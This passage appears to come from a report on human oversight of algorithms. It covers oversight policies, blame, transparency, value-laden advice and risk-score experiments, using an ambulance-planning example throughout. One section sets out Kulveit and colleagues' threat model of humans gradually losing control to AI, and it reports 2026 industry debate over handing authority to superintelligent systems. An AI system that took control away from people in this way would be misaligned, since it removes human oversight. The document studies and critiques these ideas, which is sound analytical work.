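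Shortage of time reduces checking more directly. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the more urgent a decision is, the less thoroughly the boss investigates it, and a boss who trusts the subordinate enough doesn't check at all. A dispatcher who has ten seconds to choose between three crews will probably send the one the software highlights. Boards have more time but can waste it. Aghion and Tirole observe that directors who get involved only when the annual report arrives usually have to accept it. They also find that spreading the benefit of a good decision among several owners can reduce checking, because each leaves it to the others. Twelve board members with a 300-page report on station sites may also leave the checking to one another.

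Even a member who reads all 300 pages may be unable to check the figures. Plan C's rural time of 20 minutes comes from a simulation that depends on assumptions about traffic, crews and future calls. Aghion and Tirole call information "soft" when the person receiving it can't verify it, and treat it as no more than a suggestion. Suppose the board considers one extra minute of mean response time as bad as four extra minutes of rural response time. Plan C adds two minutes to the mean, so the board would want it to cut rural time by more than eight. The simulation predicts a cut of ten, and the board votes for the plan. If the true rural time is 26 minutes, the cut is only four, and the board has voted against its own preferences even though it was shown the tradeoff.

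Dispatchers may have to fill in a form to overrule the software but not to accept its advice, just as some judges must explain any departure from a risk score. A dispatcher who fills in the form only when doing so would save a patient at least three minutes will let every two-minute error stand. Over 1,000 such calls, patients lose more than 33 hours. Even if every error delays a rural patient, no single call looks bad enough to challenge. Aghion and Tirole describe the same pattern in organisations where reversing a subordinate is burdensome, so the boss does it only when the loss is large. However, the form may also prevent careless overrides.

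Competition can remove the reviewer altogether. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect firms that keep strict human oversight to fall behind firms that hand substantial control to AI. Even a public ambulance service with no rival can face this pressure if contractors bid to run it. If one bidder lets software assign crews directly and another pays dispatchers to approve each assignment, the first can quote a lower price and perhaps a faster response. The second bidder's dispatchers could then lose their jobs even if they are excellent reviewers.

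Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. Publishing the simulation's assumptions would help members check plan C's rural figure, but it would also make the report longer.

### Green's two objections to oversight rules

Governments often respond to worries about automation by requiring a person to be involved. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 such policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the European Union's data protection regulation does. Fourteen emphasize that staff or judges may depart from an algorithm's recommendations. The other seven call for "meaningful" human input, because human involvement can be superficial.

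Green's first objection is that people can't do what these policies ask of them. A ban on solely automated decisions is easy to evade, because an agency can add an employee who approves everything. Giving people discretion to override algorithms is a stronger safeguard in principle, but in most of the research Green reviews, people overrode them in the wrong cases. None of the policies defines "meaningful" input. They suggest that reviewers should understand the system, but in some studies explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more.

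Green also gives a structural reason to expect failure, drawn from Lisanne Bainbridge's work on the "ironies of automation". An agency usually buys a system because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes. Judging whether a prediction is right can be harder than making one.

The second objection, which follows from the first, is that if reviewers can't catch a system's errors, requiring human review makes the system look safe without making it safer. Green's main example is the Loomis ruling, which relied on judges to use discretion with COMPAS scores. The court upheld the sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences. Green argues that a court worried about the tool's accuracy should have examined its accuracy, and that relying on judges' discretion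 let the court approve COMPAS without doing so.

Some official guidance goes further and treats a decision as solely automated if reviewers agree with the system too often. Green replies that an agency that expects staff to overrule a system frequently should fix it or stop using it. Aghion and Tirole give another reason to distrust the rate of agreement as a measure of authority. Subordinates don't propose what they know the boss will reject, so a boss who is never seen to overrule anyone may be powerless or firmly in control. Similarly, an ambulance board may have no reason to reject a plan in June because it made the vendor change the system's weights in January.

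Green's evidence applies better to some decisions than to others. By "oversight" Green means a person's judgment when an algorithm produces a particular prediction, and most of the studies measure whether that person made the prediction more accurate. Researchers can't score a choice between plans A and C that way, because a reviewer who accepts the forecasts and still prefers C hasn't made an error. The finding most relevant to tradeoffs comes from simulated bail and sentencing decisions, in which people shown a risk score gave risk more weight relative to other considerations. Green also acknowledges that oversight doesn't always fail. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, caught many of their screening tool's errors.

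### Who takes the blame

Oversight rules also affect who answers for a bad outcome. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a face-recognition match that was plainly wrong. According to Green, representatives of all three companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers, whose investigative work the chief called "sloppy". The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers could have investigated properly, but they hadn't chosen to use a system with known weaknesses on Black faces in the American city with the largest share of Black residents.

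Madeleine Clare Elish, whose work Green cites, calls a person in the officers' position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash, and a human operator can protect the organisation and its suppliers by absorbing the blame for a failure. If a patient dies after a 40-minute wait, an inquiry will identify the dispatcher who approved the assignment, but it is less likely to identify whoever decided to give her ten seconds to approve it.

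An agency can also promote an algorithm as reliable while saying that its staff make the decisions. Austria's employment service uses an algorithm to help decide what support to offer job seekers. It praises the algorithm as objective and precise, but tells critics that it is only a "second opinion" for staff to review. Managers can then blame a junior employee as well as the machine. Showing that employee the tradeoff makes her easier to blame, because she can't say that she didn't know about it.

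### The limits of transparency

In *Seeing without knowing*, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford question the common assumption that people can govern a system if they can see how it works. They set out ten limitations of transparency as an ideal. One is that disclosure may have no connection with power. If harmful conduct continues after everyone has seen it, the public may become more cynical. Disclosure can also conceal information, as when an organisation required to release its records prints all of them and leaves investigators to search the boxes. And it puts the work on individuals, who must find and interpret the information and need somewhere to take their complaints.

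Ananny and Crawford accept that looking inside a system can give insight and prompt further investigation, but they advise also looking across it, at the people and institutions connected to the software. Somebody who read every line of the ambulance service's planning program could learn that the rural weight is 0.55, but not that the contract forbids the service to change it or that the board receives the plans three days before it has to vote.

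The Facebook employees who tried to lower the weight on angry reactions fit this account. They had better information than almost any regulator is likely to get, but they had no authority to set the weight.

### Losing influence gradually

Kulveit and colleagues apply the argument about competition to whole societies. They think economies and states serve people fairly well for two reasons. People deliberately steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Economies and states also depend on people to work, pay taxes and serve in armies, which gives governments a reason to educate citizens and keep their consent. If AI could do nearly all of the work, that dependence would fade, and votes and strikes would lose much of their power. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens.

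People could lose authority without any AI system seizing power, and each step could look sensible to whoever takes it. A thousand boards might each see a tradeoff clearly and decide, correctly, that a machine would handle it better, without any of them voting on the combined effect. Economic pressure could also spread into politics, since companies that gain from replacing people would have money to spend on changing the rules. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this.

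The argument is a forecast, and its early steps are better supported than its later ones. Firms do face pressure to automate, but labour's share of American national income had stayed near 60% for over a century when Kulveit and colleagues wrote, so the dependence they describe was still strong. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technical progress while people lose power. Oversight also doesn't always put a firm at a competitive disadvantage. If an ambulance contractor's insurer charges more for unreviewed decisions, or the county writes review into the contract, a bidder that keeps its dispatchers may win.

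AI companies argued publicly about a version of this worry in November 2026. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some employees at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, thought humanity would hand authority to superintelligent systems, meaning ones far more capable than people, and in many cases should. Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI, though Amodei had also said that people would want to stay in charge of many decisions even if that made the decisions worse. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI defended human control. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, had already told an audience at Harvard that the industry accepted the loss of human control because people thought it inevitable, whether or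 not they thought it good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) reported for Newsweek that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will. Axios stood by its report. Amodei distinguished between AI governing society, which he opposes, and AI completing a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, which he often favours. He also accused rival executives of using phrases like "human control and agency" without substantially changing what they build. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, he was accusing them of offering people only formal authority.

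His distinction is clear for a tyrant and for a cancer drug, but many of the systems in this dispute fall on both sides of it. Planning ambulance stations is a task with a beginning and an end, but it also determines which patients wait half an hour. Whether a planning program is completing a task or governing people depends largely on who set the weights and whether anyone can still change them.

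### Necessary but not sufficient

Supporters of showing tradeoffs to people can accept much of this. Nyrup, Whittlestone and Cave asked for human oversight as well as disclosure. Supporters can reply that people need to see a tradeoff before they can contest it, even if seeing it isn't enough, and that hiding it is worse. Loomis couldn't properly contest how COMPAS used gender, whereas Facebook's staff could see the weight on anger reactions and argue about it until it fell to zero.

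Research on public bodies supports the claim that visibility alone does not give people authority. GSDRC's *The uncertain relationship between transparency and accountability*, a summary of work by the political scientist Jonathan Fox, says that access to information makes an institution transparent, but accountability also requires the capacity to punish or to compensate. In the United States, campaigners drew wide media attention to farm subsidies, but government payments to large agribusinesses still went up. Disclosure also needs capable readers, and *Transparent to whom* concludes that nobody can hold algorithms accountable without a critical audience.

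Hiding a tradeoff is probably not always worse than showing it, because people can see a tradeoff without gaining any control over it. Suppose an ambulance service lets software assign crews, and its chief executive answers publicly for the results. Residents who don't like the waiting times know whom to blame. Now suppose the service shows each tradeoff to a dispatcher, who has ten seconds to approve the software's choice. The software decides as much as it did before, but the chief executive, who has the power to change the system, can now shift blame to the dispatcher. If Green is right, the service may also find it easier to keep a bad system, because a person appears to be checking it.

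People can also have authority over a tradeoff without seeing it. A legal guarantee that ambulances reach nine in ten rural patients within 25 minutes would rule out plans A and B, whatever weights the software used and whether or not anybody had seen them. Several American jurisdictions have banned police use of face recognition, and voters don't need to understand confidence thresholds for a ban to work. In both cases people need to know something about results, but they don't need to see a list of options.

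The reply is strongest where outsiders can act on what they see. A rural campaigner who learns that the software considered 3.8 million plans can ask why the board saw three, and an independent analyst can rerun the simulation behind plan C. The reply is weak where the obstacle is time or competition. A clearer display does little for a dispatcher who has ten seconds to decide, and a contractor that shows its staff every tradeoff can still lose to a competitor that has no staff.

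## Whether a system can lay out options without taking sides

An ambulance board with plenty of time and the power to reject every plan still depends on whoever prepares the plans. Supporters of showing tradeoffs to people assume that software can supply the facts, such as forecast response times, while the board supplies the values. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether scientific advisers can leave value judgments to others in this way, and much of that argument applies to software.

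### Rudner and Jeffrey on scientific advice

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that advisers can't keep values out of their advice. Part of a scientist's job is to accept or reject hypotheses. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so the scientist has to decide when it is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. A laboratory should require much stronger evidence to conclude that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than to conclude that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously asked the question.

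Scientists choose which problems to study and have prejudices like everyone else, but Rudner thought these facts were too weak a basis for concluding that scientists make value judgments as part of science. An opponent can reply that choosing a problem comes before the science and that prejudice is just bad science. Deciding whether the evidence is strong enough is harder to dismiss, because on his view nobody can do science without making that decision.

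In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) argued that scientists should report how probable each hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and let other people decide what to do. For example, a doctor might want a batch of polio vaccine for a child, and a vet might want it for a pet monkey. Both depend on the same hypothesis, that the batch contains no live virus, but the consequences of being wrong are very different.

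Suppose, using invented figures, that tests show a 1% chance of contamination. For the child, using a contaminated batch is 1,000 times as bad as wasting a good one, and for the monkey it is 20 times as bad. By the threshold formula, the doctor should discard the batch if the chance is above about 0.1%, and the vet should discard it if the chance is above about 5%. A laboratory that announced only "safe" or "unsafe" would give one of them bad advice, and applying the doctor's stricter standard to everybody would lead the vet to discard a batch worth using. If the laboratory reports the 1% chance instead, the doctor can correctly discard the batch and the vet can correctly use it.

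Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a chance of 1% has accepted the hypothesis that the chance is 1%, and could be wrong about that too. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than other hypotheses, but he counted the objection among the most serious against his view and admitted that such difficulties might be fatal to it.

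The objection matters more for some users than for others. If the true chance of contamination could be anywhere from 0.5% to 2%, the doctor should still discard the batch and the vet should still use it, but someone with a threshold of 1.5% could make the wrong choice. An error in a forecast changes a decision only when it moves the estimate across that user's threshold, but a forecast with many users will probably have some whose thresholds are close to the estimate.

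### Values that enter before the forecast

In Jeffrey's example, the laboratory already has its test results. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas argues that values enter earlier, when scientists choose methods, label data and interpret results. Any of these choices can be wrong, and when governments use the findings, the error may harm people other than the scientist.

The main example is a 1978 study of dioxin, a toxic chemical. Researchers gave three groups of rats different doses for two years, gave a fourth group none, and examined slides of the rats' livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups of experts re-examined the slides and reached different conclusions about how much cancer there was. Classifying doubtful slides as healthy makes dioxin look safer and can lead to weak regulation, while classifying them as cancerous can lead to needless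 regulation. An industry-sponsored review in the 1990s helped to weaken water-quality standards in Maine. Pathologists decide how to treat the doubtful slides before anyone calculates a probability of cancer.

Scientists could instead estimate how uncertain each label is and carry that uncertainty through to the final result. Douglas replies that they often can't measure it. Studies of disease in human populations rely on death certificates, which are unreliable for some rare cancers, and nobody knows the error rate well. Even where scientists can estimate the uncertainty, they still have to judge whether the estimate is good enough, as Rudner argued. Douglas adds that each step back makes the judgement harder to see.

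The philosopher Gregor Betz defends the older ideal of value-free science. He argues that scientists who can't be sure of a precise claim can give a range, or say what follows if certain assumptions hold, and keep weakening the claim until nobody could reasonably doubt it. His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which advises its authors to report less precise findings where the evidence is thinner. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* argues against Betz that the panel still has to translate its findings for its readers, so hedging doesn't solve the problem.

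Hedging also requires a choice about how precise to be. Suppose planners are unsure of the rural response time under plan C. A range of 10 to 45 minutes is almost certainly right, but it doesn't help the board compare plan C with plan A, whose response time is 30 minutes. A narrower range, such as 18 to 23 minutes, would be useful but might be wrong. To choose a range, the planners must decide whether it is worse to mislead the board or to tell it very little. They could avoid this choice by showing every simulated result, but then the board would have thousands of figures to read.

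In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele treats the problem as partly one of communication. Advisers have to put their results into some form, and Steele concludes that, for deep-seated practical reasons, they can't do this without making value judgements.

None of this shows that advisers should stop trying to limit their influence. In *Du Bois' Democratic Defence of the Value Free Ideal*, Bright (2017) traces W. E. B. Du Bois's case for value-free science to a view about the place of science in a democracy. An adviser who accepts that view has a reason to leave as much as possible to voters and their representatives, even if some judgements are unavoidable. For example, the dioxin pathologists had to choose how to label the doubtful slides, but they could leave it to others to decide how much dioxin a river may contain.

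### Risk scores and Jeffrey's reply

Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, applies these arguments to machine learning. A program that recognises human shapes will sometimes be wrong. An accuracy of 70% might be acceptable if the program switches on office lights, but not if it stops a car from hitting pedestrians. No amount of data can settle how accurate the program needs to be. Johnson sees both sides of the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, as making Rudner's argument. Critics emphasise the harm to Black defendants whom the tool wrongly labels high risk, and defenders say that judges would make worse mistakes without it.

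A defender of COMPAS could argue, along Jeffrey's lines, that the tool only estimates risk and judges decide what to do about it. The developer's guide for practitioners places the tool in the first of five case management steps, assessment, which leaves interpretation and planning to people. A court could use the same score to refuse bail or to choose who gets help to avoid reoffending, just as the doctor and the vet could use the same probability differently.

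Johnson gives several reasons why the reply helps little. Risk scores influence judges whatever the developers intend. Most machine-learning programs also go beyond estimating probabilities and sort people into categories or trigger actions. This second reason applies to many programs now in use but hardly to surfacing, whose supporters want software to stop before the decision. Johnson leaves open whether a computer's probabilities follow from the evidence more mechanically than a scientist's do. If so, Rudner's objection would be weaker.

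The choices developers make before a program produces any score are harder to avoid. A simplifying assumption can favor one group, even though scientists usually consider simplicity a politically neutral virtue. In 1992 American regulators approved the sleeping pill Ambien at the same dose for men and women. Twenty years later, research on driving the morning after found that doctors had been prescribing women nearly twice the dose they should have had. Assuming that one dose suited everyone had meant treating male bodies as standard. An ambulance simulation that uses one average driving speed for the whole county makes a similar simplification. If it overestimates speeds on country lanes, its rural forecasts will be too optimistic under every plan, even if no one who built it had a view about rural patients.

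### Gans on learning first and applying preferences later

Separating facts from values as far as possible might lead to better decisions, even if nobody can separate them completely. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, studies when it does. Developers who know that a miss is worse than a false alarm can build that into training by penalising misses more heavily. Or they can train the program to give accurate probabilities, then account for the greater harm of a miss when they set the decision threshold.

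If a program could learn every distinction in the data, training it with or without built-in preferences could lead to the same decisions. In practice it can't, because data and computing power are limited and developers add penalties for complexity. Gans assumes that building in preferences reduces the benefit of learning fine distinctions. The program's probabilities then move closer to the average. If so, training without preferences does at least as well for every later user, however that user weighs the two errors.

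The emergency-call software has a threshold of 0.2 and weights a miss at 4 and a false alarm at 1. Suppose calls come in two equally common groups, with cardiac arrest risks of 0.1 and 0.4.

With a predictor that separates the groups, crews go only to the second. In the first group, one call in ten is a miss with a loss of 4, so the average loss is 0.4. In the second, six calls in ten are false alarms, for an average loss of 0.6. The overall average is 0.5. A predictor that merges the groups gives every call a risk of 0.25, which is above the threshold, so crews go to every call. Three-quarters of those trips are false alarms, and the average loss is 0.75.

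Other services might attach a different cost to a miss.

| Cost of a miss (false alarm = 1) | Threshold | Average loss, groups separated | Average loss, groups merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 19 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Separating the groups never does worse, because a service that wants to treat both groups alike can still ignore the difference between 0.1 and 0.4. It couldn't recover that difference from the merged figure alone. This is a practical argument for Jeffrey's division of labour, which is useful when people disagree about how bad each kind of mistake is, or may change their minds, because the service can move its threshold without retraining the program.

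The assumption about learning can fail, though. Developers usually multiply the penalty for each kind of error by a weight, and Gans proves that with this method the assumption holds only if neither weight is above 1. Weights of 1 for misses and 0.25 for false alarms meet this condition, but weights of 4 and 1 don't, even though the ratio is the same. The larger penalties strengthen the incentive to learn detail, even though doing so takes resources, so the program with built-in preferences could learn more than the one without them. Gans recommends that developers check the condition and keep the overall size of the penalties fixed when they compare methods.

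The theorem also requires one program to be better informed overall than the other. If one is better at spotting cardiac arrest in older callers and the other in younger callers, the theorem may not rank them.

In this theorem, "preference-free" means only that training rewards the program for reporting its actual probability estimates. Several training rules do that, and under Gans's assumptions a program learns more from some than from others. The theorem also takes the predicted outcome as given. Optum could have trained a program this way to predict which patients would be expensive, with no preference between errors, and its forecasts would still have understated illness among Black patients.

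### When full information takes too much attention

The theorem assumes that users can interpret a probability and apply the right threshold without effort, which a dispatcher with ten seconds can't do. Gans therefore accounts for the attention users need, which rises with the amount of information in the score, and finds that the result can reverse. Building in preferences is better when the attention it saves is worth more than the information it loses.

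In the cardiac arrest example, separating the groups reduces the average loss from 0.75 to 0.5. Suppose reading and interpreting a score takes time worth 0.3 of a false alarm on each call. The total loss with separate scores is then 0.8, which is worse than the 0.75 from sending a crew to every call without reading scores. The detailed scores are better only if the loss from reading them is below 0.25.

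The reversal depends on a rigid display, because extra information would never hurt users who could simplify a score without effort. Gans points out that designers can often keep the detailed program and show something simpler on the screen, such as a few risk bands or a recommendation. That could provide most of the benefit of both methods.

But whoever draws the bands makes a choice that training had left open. If "low risk" covers everything below 0.15, the two groups of calls get different labels. If it covers everything below 0.45, they get the same label, and the dispatcher is no better off than with the merged score. The preference has moved from the training code to the display, where a manager can at least find and change it more easily.

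### How a menu carries values

The choice of measures used to describe the options also affects which plans the board sees. If the table showed only mean response time, plan A would beat plans B and C, and the software would remove both before the meeting. Adding a measure can bring a plan back. A plan with a mean of 8.5 minutes and a rural figure of 28 loses to plan B on both, but if it gave ambulance crews the shortest journey to work, a column for commuting would put it back on the Pareto frontier.

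Averages can hide a conflict. Stanford's course slides *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* advise developers to report that a system is 98% accurate for one group and 87% for another, instead of giving a single figure of 95%. Both descriptions are true if the first group makes up nearly three-quarters of the people, but readers who see only the average won't know there is anything to decide.

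Measures that are easy to put into a formula can displace others. Narayanan (2026), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, says software for allocating donated organs has favoured aims such as saving the most lives over other moral considerations, including what particular patients deserve. He thinks this large shift in medical ethics happened with little public awareness or debate.

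Someone also has to decide which options to look for. Narayanan notes that researchers have been far more eager to study the tradeoff between accuracy and fairness in software than changes to the organisation around it, such as recruiting more applicants from underrepresented groups. Researchers who study welfare programs often assume a fixed budget and ask which applicants should get help. But prediction also costs money, and under some conditions a public body would do more good by using a cheaper, cruder model and spending the savings on applicants.

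Bail research has a similar gap, because studies that compare judges with software often avoid asking how many people a court should detain. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, whose work Narayanan cites, addressed that question by having survey respondents choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. Respondents considered even short periods in jail so bad that the researchers concluded no existing tool could identify people risky enough to justify detention. Other methods might give a different answer, but a city choosing among programs that all detain as many people as judges do now could not consider changing that number.

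How thoroughly planners search for options also affects the choice. Suppose they test 10,000 arrangements close to the existing stations and only 100 elsewhere. They find plan C, which has a mean of 9.0 minutes and a rural figure of 20. A longer search would have found a plan with the same rural figure and a mean of 8.4. A board that values one minute of mean response at six rural minutes will reject C in favour of A, because C adds two minutes to the mean and so would have to save twelve rural minutes, but it saves only ten. The board would have accepted the missing plan, which also saves ten but adds only 1.4 minutes to the mean and so needs to save just 8.4. Every figure in the table is correct, but the board makes the wrong choice by its own standards. An author who favoured plan A could produce this result on purpose, without falsifying anything, by putting less effort into the rural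 plans.

A language model that drafts the options may narrow them without anyone intending it. Developers commonly adjust these models to produce more of the answers that people rate highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Gans shows that, when the ratings are accurate, this multiplies an answer's original probability by a factor proportional to e^(r/λ), where r is its rating and λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model originally drafts town-centred and rural station plans equally often. If town plans are rated 1.0 and rural plans 0.8, and λ is 0.05, the adjusted model drafts a rural plan about once in 56 attempts. A board that asks for ten independent drafts has about a one-in-six chance of getting at least one rural plan.

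Rural plans are rated only slightly lower, but strong training almost removes them from the menu. Gans proves that when some users' priorities differ from those used in training and favour a different answer, sufficiently strong training does worse than keeping all the answers and picking the best one for each user. The proof compares such training with an ideal system that can always find the best answer, so it shows what the training loses but doesn't show that a practical alternative would do better.

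The display can also suggest an exchange rate, because charting software often fits each axis to the data. On a square chart of plans A, B and C, the 2-minute range of mean response times would take up as much space as the 10-minute range of rural times. One minute of mean response time would look as big as five rural minutes, which is the rate that equal weights imply. Adding plan D, with its rural time of 50 minutes, would stretch the rural axis to cover 30 minutes and shrink the visible rural gap between A and C to a third of its former size. The weighted sum has the same rescaling problem, so leaving out weights does not avoid it.

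A list of efficient plans doesn't separate trivial conflicts from grave ones. It can include a plan that saves six seconds by leaving a village with no cover, alongside plans that barely differ. The software could flag serious conflicts, but somebody would have to define "serious". For example, a warning on every plan with a rural figure above 25 minutes would mark A and B but not C, which comes close to recommending C.

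Asking the board for abstract weights instead of showing it plans wouldn't solve the problem. Narayanan draws on a 1959 paper by the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued that officials can find out how they rank competing values only by choosing between particular policies. A person may prefer speed to accuracy in one decision but not in another, where speed means giving up more. If Lindblom is right, a board should see real plans, but leaving some plans out then also limits what its members can learn about their own priorities.

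### Conflicts between metrics and conflicts between values

A system that lays out options can show a conflict between values where there is none. In *Disciplining Deliberation*, Fazelpour (2024) examines two tradeoffs that people often treat as facts about AI, one between accuracy and fairness and the other between accuracy and interpretability (how well people can understand a model). Fazelpour thinks it is often wrong to assume, as many writers do, that society must give up some of one value to get more of the other because one measurement of a model falls as another rises.

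A fairness requirement limits which models developers may choose, so the best model that meets it can't be more accurate than the best model overall. But many different models may be almost equally accurate, and some may already meet the requirement. Developers have to look for these models before they can say that fairness reduces accuracy.

Even when two metrics do conflict, the values behind them may be compatible. Fazelpour gives three reasons: a metric may not measure what matters, a model is only one part of the process that produces a decision, and the effects of using the model develop over time. Accepting a worse score on one metric can therefore serve both values.

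Optum's patient-scoring system illustrates the first ground. Suppose a hospital replaces it with a program that predicts illness instead of cost. The hospital wants to find the people who most need care, and by that standard the new program could be both more accurate and fairer. But it will probably be worse at predicting cost, so a chart that defined accuracy by cost would show the hospital giving up accuracy to treat Black patients more fairly. A board that accepted the chart's labels might debate a tradeoff it didn't need to make.

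The second ground matters whenever people work with the software. Narayanan says hardly anybody measures the cost of human involvement in automated decisions. If a slightly more accurate model is much harder to explain, oversight and appeals may take staff so much longer that the organisation is worse off. A chart of the model's accuracy would show only the improvement. The third ground could apply to police patrols. Sending some officers to places where the software predicts little crime may reduce the software's measured success this month but give it better records to learn from later.

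Fazelpour says that looking at the wider process often reveals new conflicts, and doesn't claim that real ones disappear. The argument is also weaker for the ambulance plans, because patients care about minutes in a way they don't care about a hospital's forecast of their bills. Even so, the service might train volunteers in remote villages to give first aid until a crew arrives, which could make plan A much less dangerous for rural patients without moving a station. Software that only chooses station sites would never suggest this.

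### Declaring the choices behind a menu

Even if no list of options is neutral, its designers can make fewer choices for other people and disclose the ones they still make. This aim fits the value-free ideal as Dressel states it in *Inductive risk*, which is that scientists should avoid significant value judgements "as much as possible". On this version, an adviser who can't avoid one such judgement should still avoid the others where possible.

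Carrier (2021), in *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, suggests that advisers state social values as separate premises, without endorsing them, and prepare several policy packages that serve different goals. The ambulance service's planners might prepare one set of plans for the fastest average response, one for the shortest rural waits and one for the lowest cost, putting equal effort into each. They would still choose which goals to include, but no included goal would get worse plans because a planner had little interest in it.

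Stanford's slides include a template for developers to record a technical choice, which value it favours, which it sacrifices, who benefits, who is harmed and what they have done to limit the harm. Rudner similarly argued in 1953 that objectivity lies at least partly in being precise about an inquiry's value judgements. A record can't list every choice, and a board may not read a long one. But if a single line showed that the planners had tested 10,000 arrangements near the existing stations and 100 elsewhere, a rural board member would have good reason to ask for another search.

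## Whether people shown a tradeoff decide it themselves

Suppose the ambulance board sees plans A, B and C with honest figures. The software highlights plan A, and the board votes for it. The members may have weighed town against country and preferred A. They may have missed a mistake in the forecast for plan C. Or the screen may have made them care more about mean response time than they did that morning. The minutes would look the same in every case, so we can learn little about who decided by counting how often people follow a system.

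Researchers can tell these possibilities apart by planting an error, or by showing the same case to some people with a score and to others without one. Most of the evidence comes from American criminal courts, where some judges have worked with risk scores for more than twenty years.

### A risk score can change what people weigh

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2020) tested whether seeing a risk score changes people's priorities as well as their forecasts. They recruited 2,140 Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. About half played a judge deciding whether to detain or release defendants before trial, and the rest played an official deciding whether to approve or refuse government loans for home improvements. Everyone read short profiles. Some also saw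 a program's estimate of the risk, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, but no recommendation.

A score can change a decision by correcting someone's estimate of the risk, which is its purpose. It can also change how much weight they give risk relative to other aims, such as a defendant's liberty or help for poorer applicants. Green and Chen asked a quarter of the participants only for estimates and the others only for decisions, because asking for both would have made everyone think about risk. They used the average estimate for each defendant or applicant as a stand-in for what the deciders believed the risk to be.

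| | Loans, no score | Loans, score shown | Bail, no score | Bail, score shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimate of risk | 38.5% | 24.3% | 40.6% | 38.9% |
| Share refused or detained | 22.1% | 23.1% | 44.5% | 42.1% |
| Chance of refusal or detention at an estimated risk of 30% | 8.7% | 18.8% | 28% | 22% |
| Estimated risk at which refusal or detention becomes more likely than not | 69% | 52% | 46% | 45% |

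The last row follows from the curves that Green and Chen fitted to the decisions. In the loans task, the score made people's estimates more accurate and much lower, but people refused about as many applicants as before. Simulations suggest that refusals would have fallen from 22.2% to 14.9% if the score had changed only the estimates, but they rose to 23.2%.

Under the threshold formula, refusing applicants above 69% implies that turning away a good borrower is about 2.2 times as bad as lending to one who defaults, while refusing them above 52% implies that it is only 1.1 times as bad. The change implies that participants roughly halved the value they put on helping a good applicant, though nobody had asked them to.

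In the bail task, the risk level at which participants switched from release to detention hardly changed. Participants who saw the score released more of the people they thought safe and detained more of those they thought risky, so they gave risk more weight relative to everything else in the profile. Green and Chen estimate that this shift widened the gap between Black and white detention rates from 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points.

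The participants don't seem to have noticed this. Afterwards, those who had seen a score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who hadn't.

The loans result has a less worrying explanation. Few people know what default rate to expect, and without the score they may have written down numbers that meant little to them. If the deciders never thought in percentages and just refused the fifth or so of applicants who looked worst, the score corrected other people's estimates but didn't change the deciders' priorities. The experiment can't fully exclude this explanation, because no participant gave both an estimate and a decision, though Green and Chen say their data rule out a different one, that the score only made people more confident. Whichever explanation is right, better forecasts didn't produce the extra loans that a supporter of such tools would expect.

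The participants also weren't officials. In an earlier experiment that Green and Chen describe, 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions. Seeing a risk score made them more likely to jail a poor defendant and less likely to jail a better-off one. The experiment didn't measure the judges' own estimates of risk, so it's unclear whether the score changed their beliefs or their priorities.

### When judges depart from a score on purpose

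Real judges seem to keep at least some of their own values when a risk score conflicts with those values. In the early 2000s, Virginia added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines for people convicted of nonviolent felonies. The state wanted to keep low-risk offenders out of jail and prison, and it left the final decision to judges.

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared offenders whose risk scores fell just on either side of the cutoff for recommending diversion, a sentence without jail or prison. Those who narrowly qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those who narrowly missed, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. So the score influenced judges, but they diverted fewer than half of the offenders for whom the guidelines recommended diversion.

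Many of the departures concerned age. Young people reoffend more often, so they get high scores. But judges have long been more lenient with them because they consider young people less to blame. After Virginia adopted the scores, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. It would have risen by 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. Young defendants' sentences became 12% longer relative to those of older defendants, compared with 53% under full compliance.

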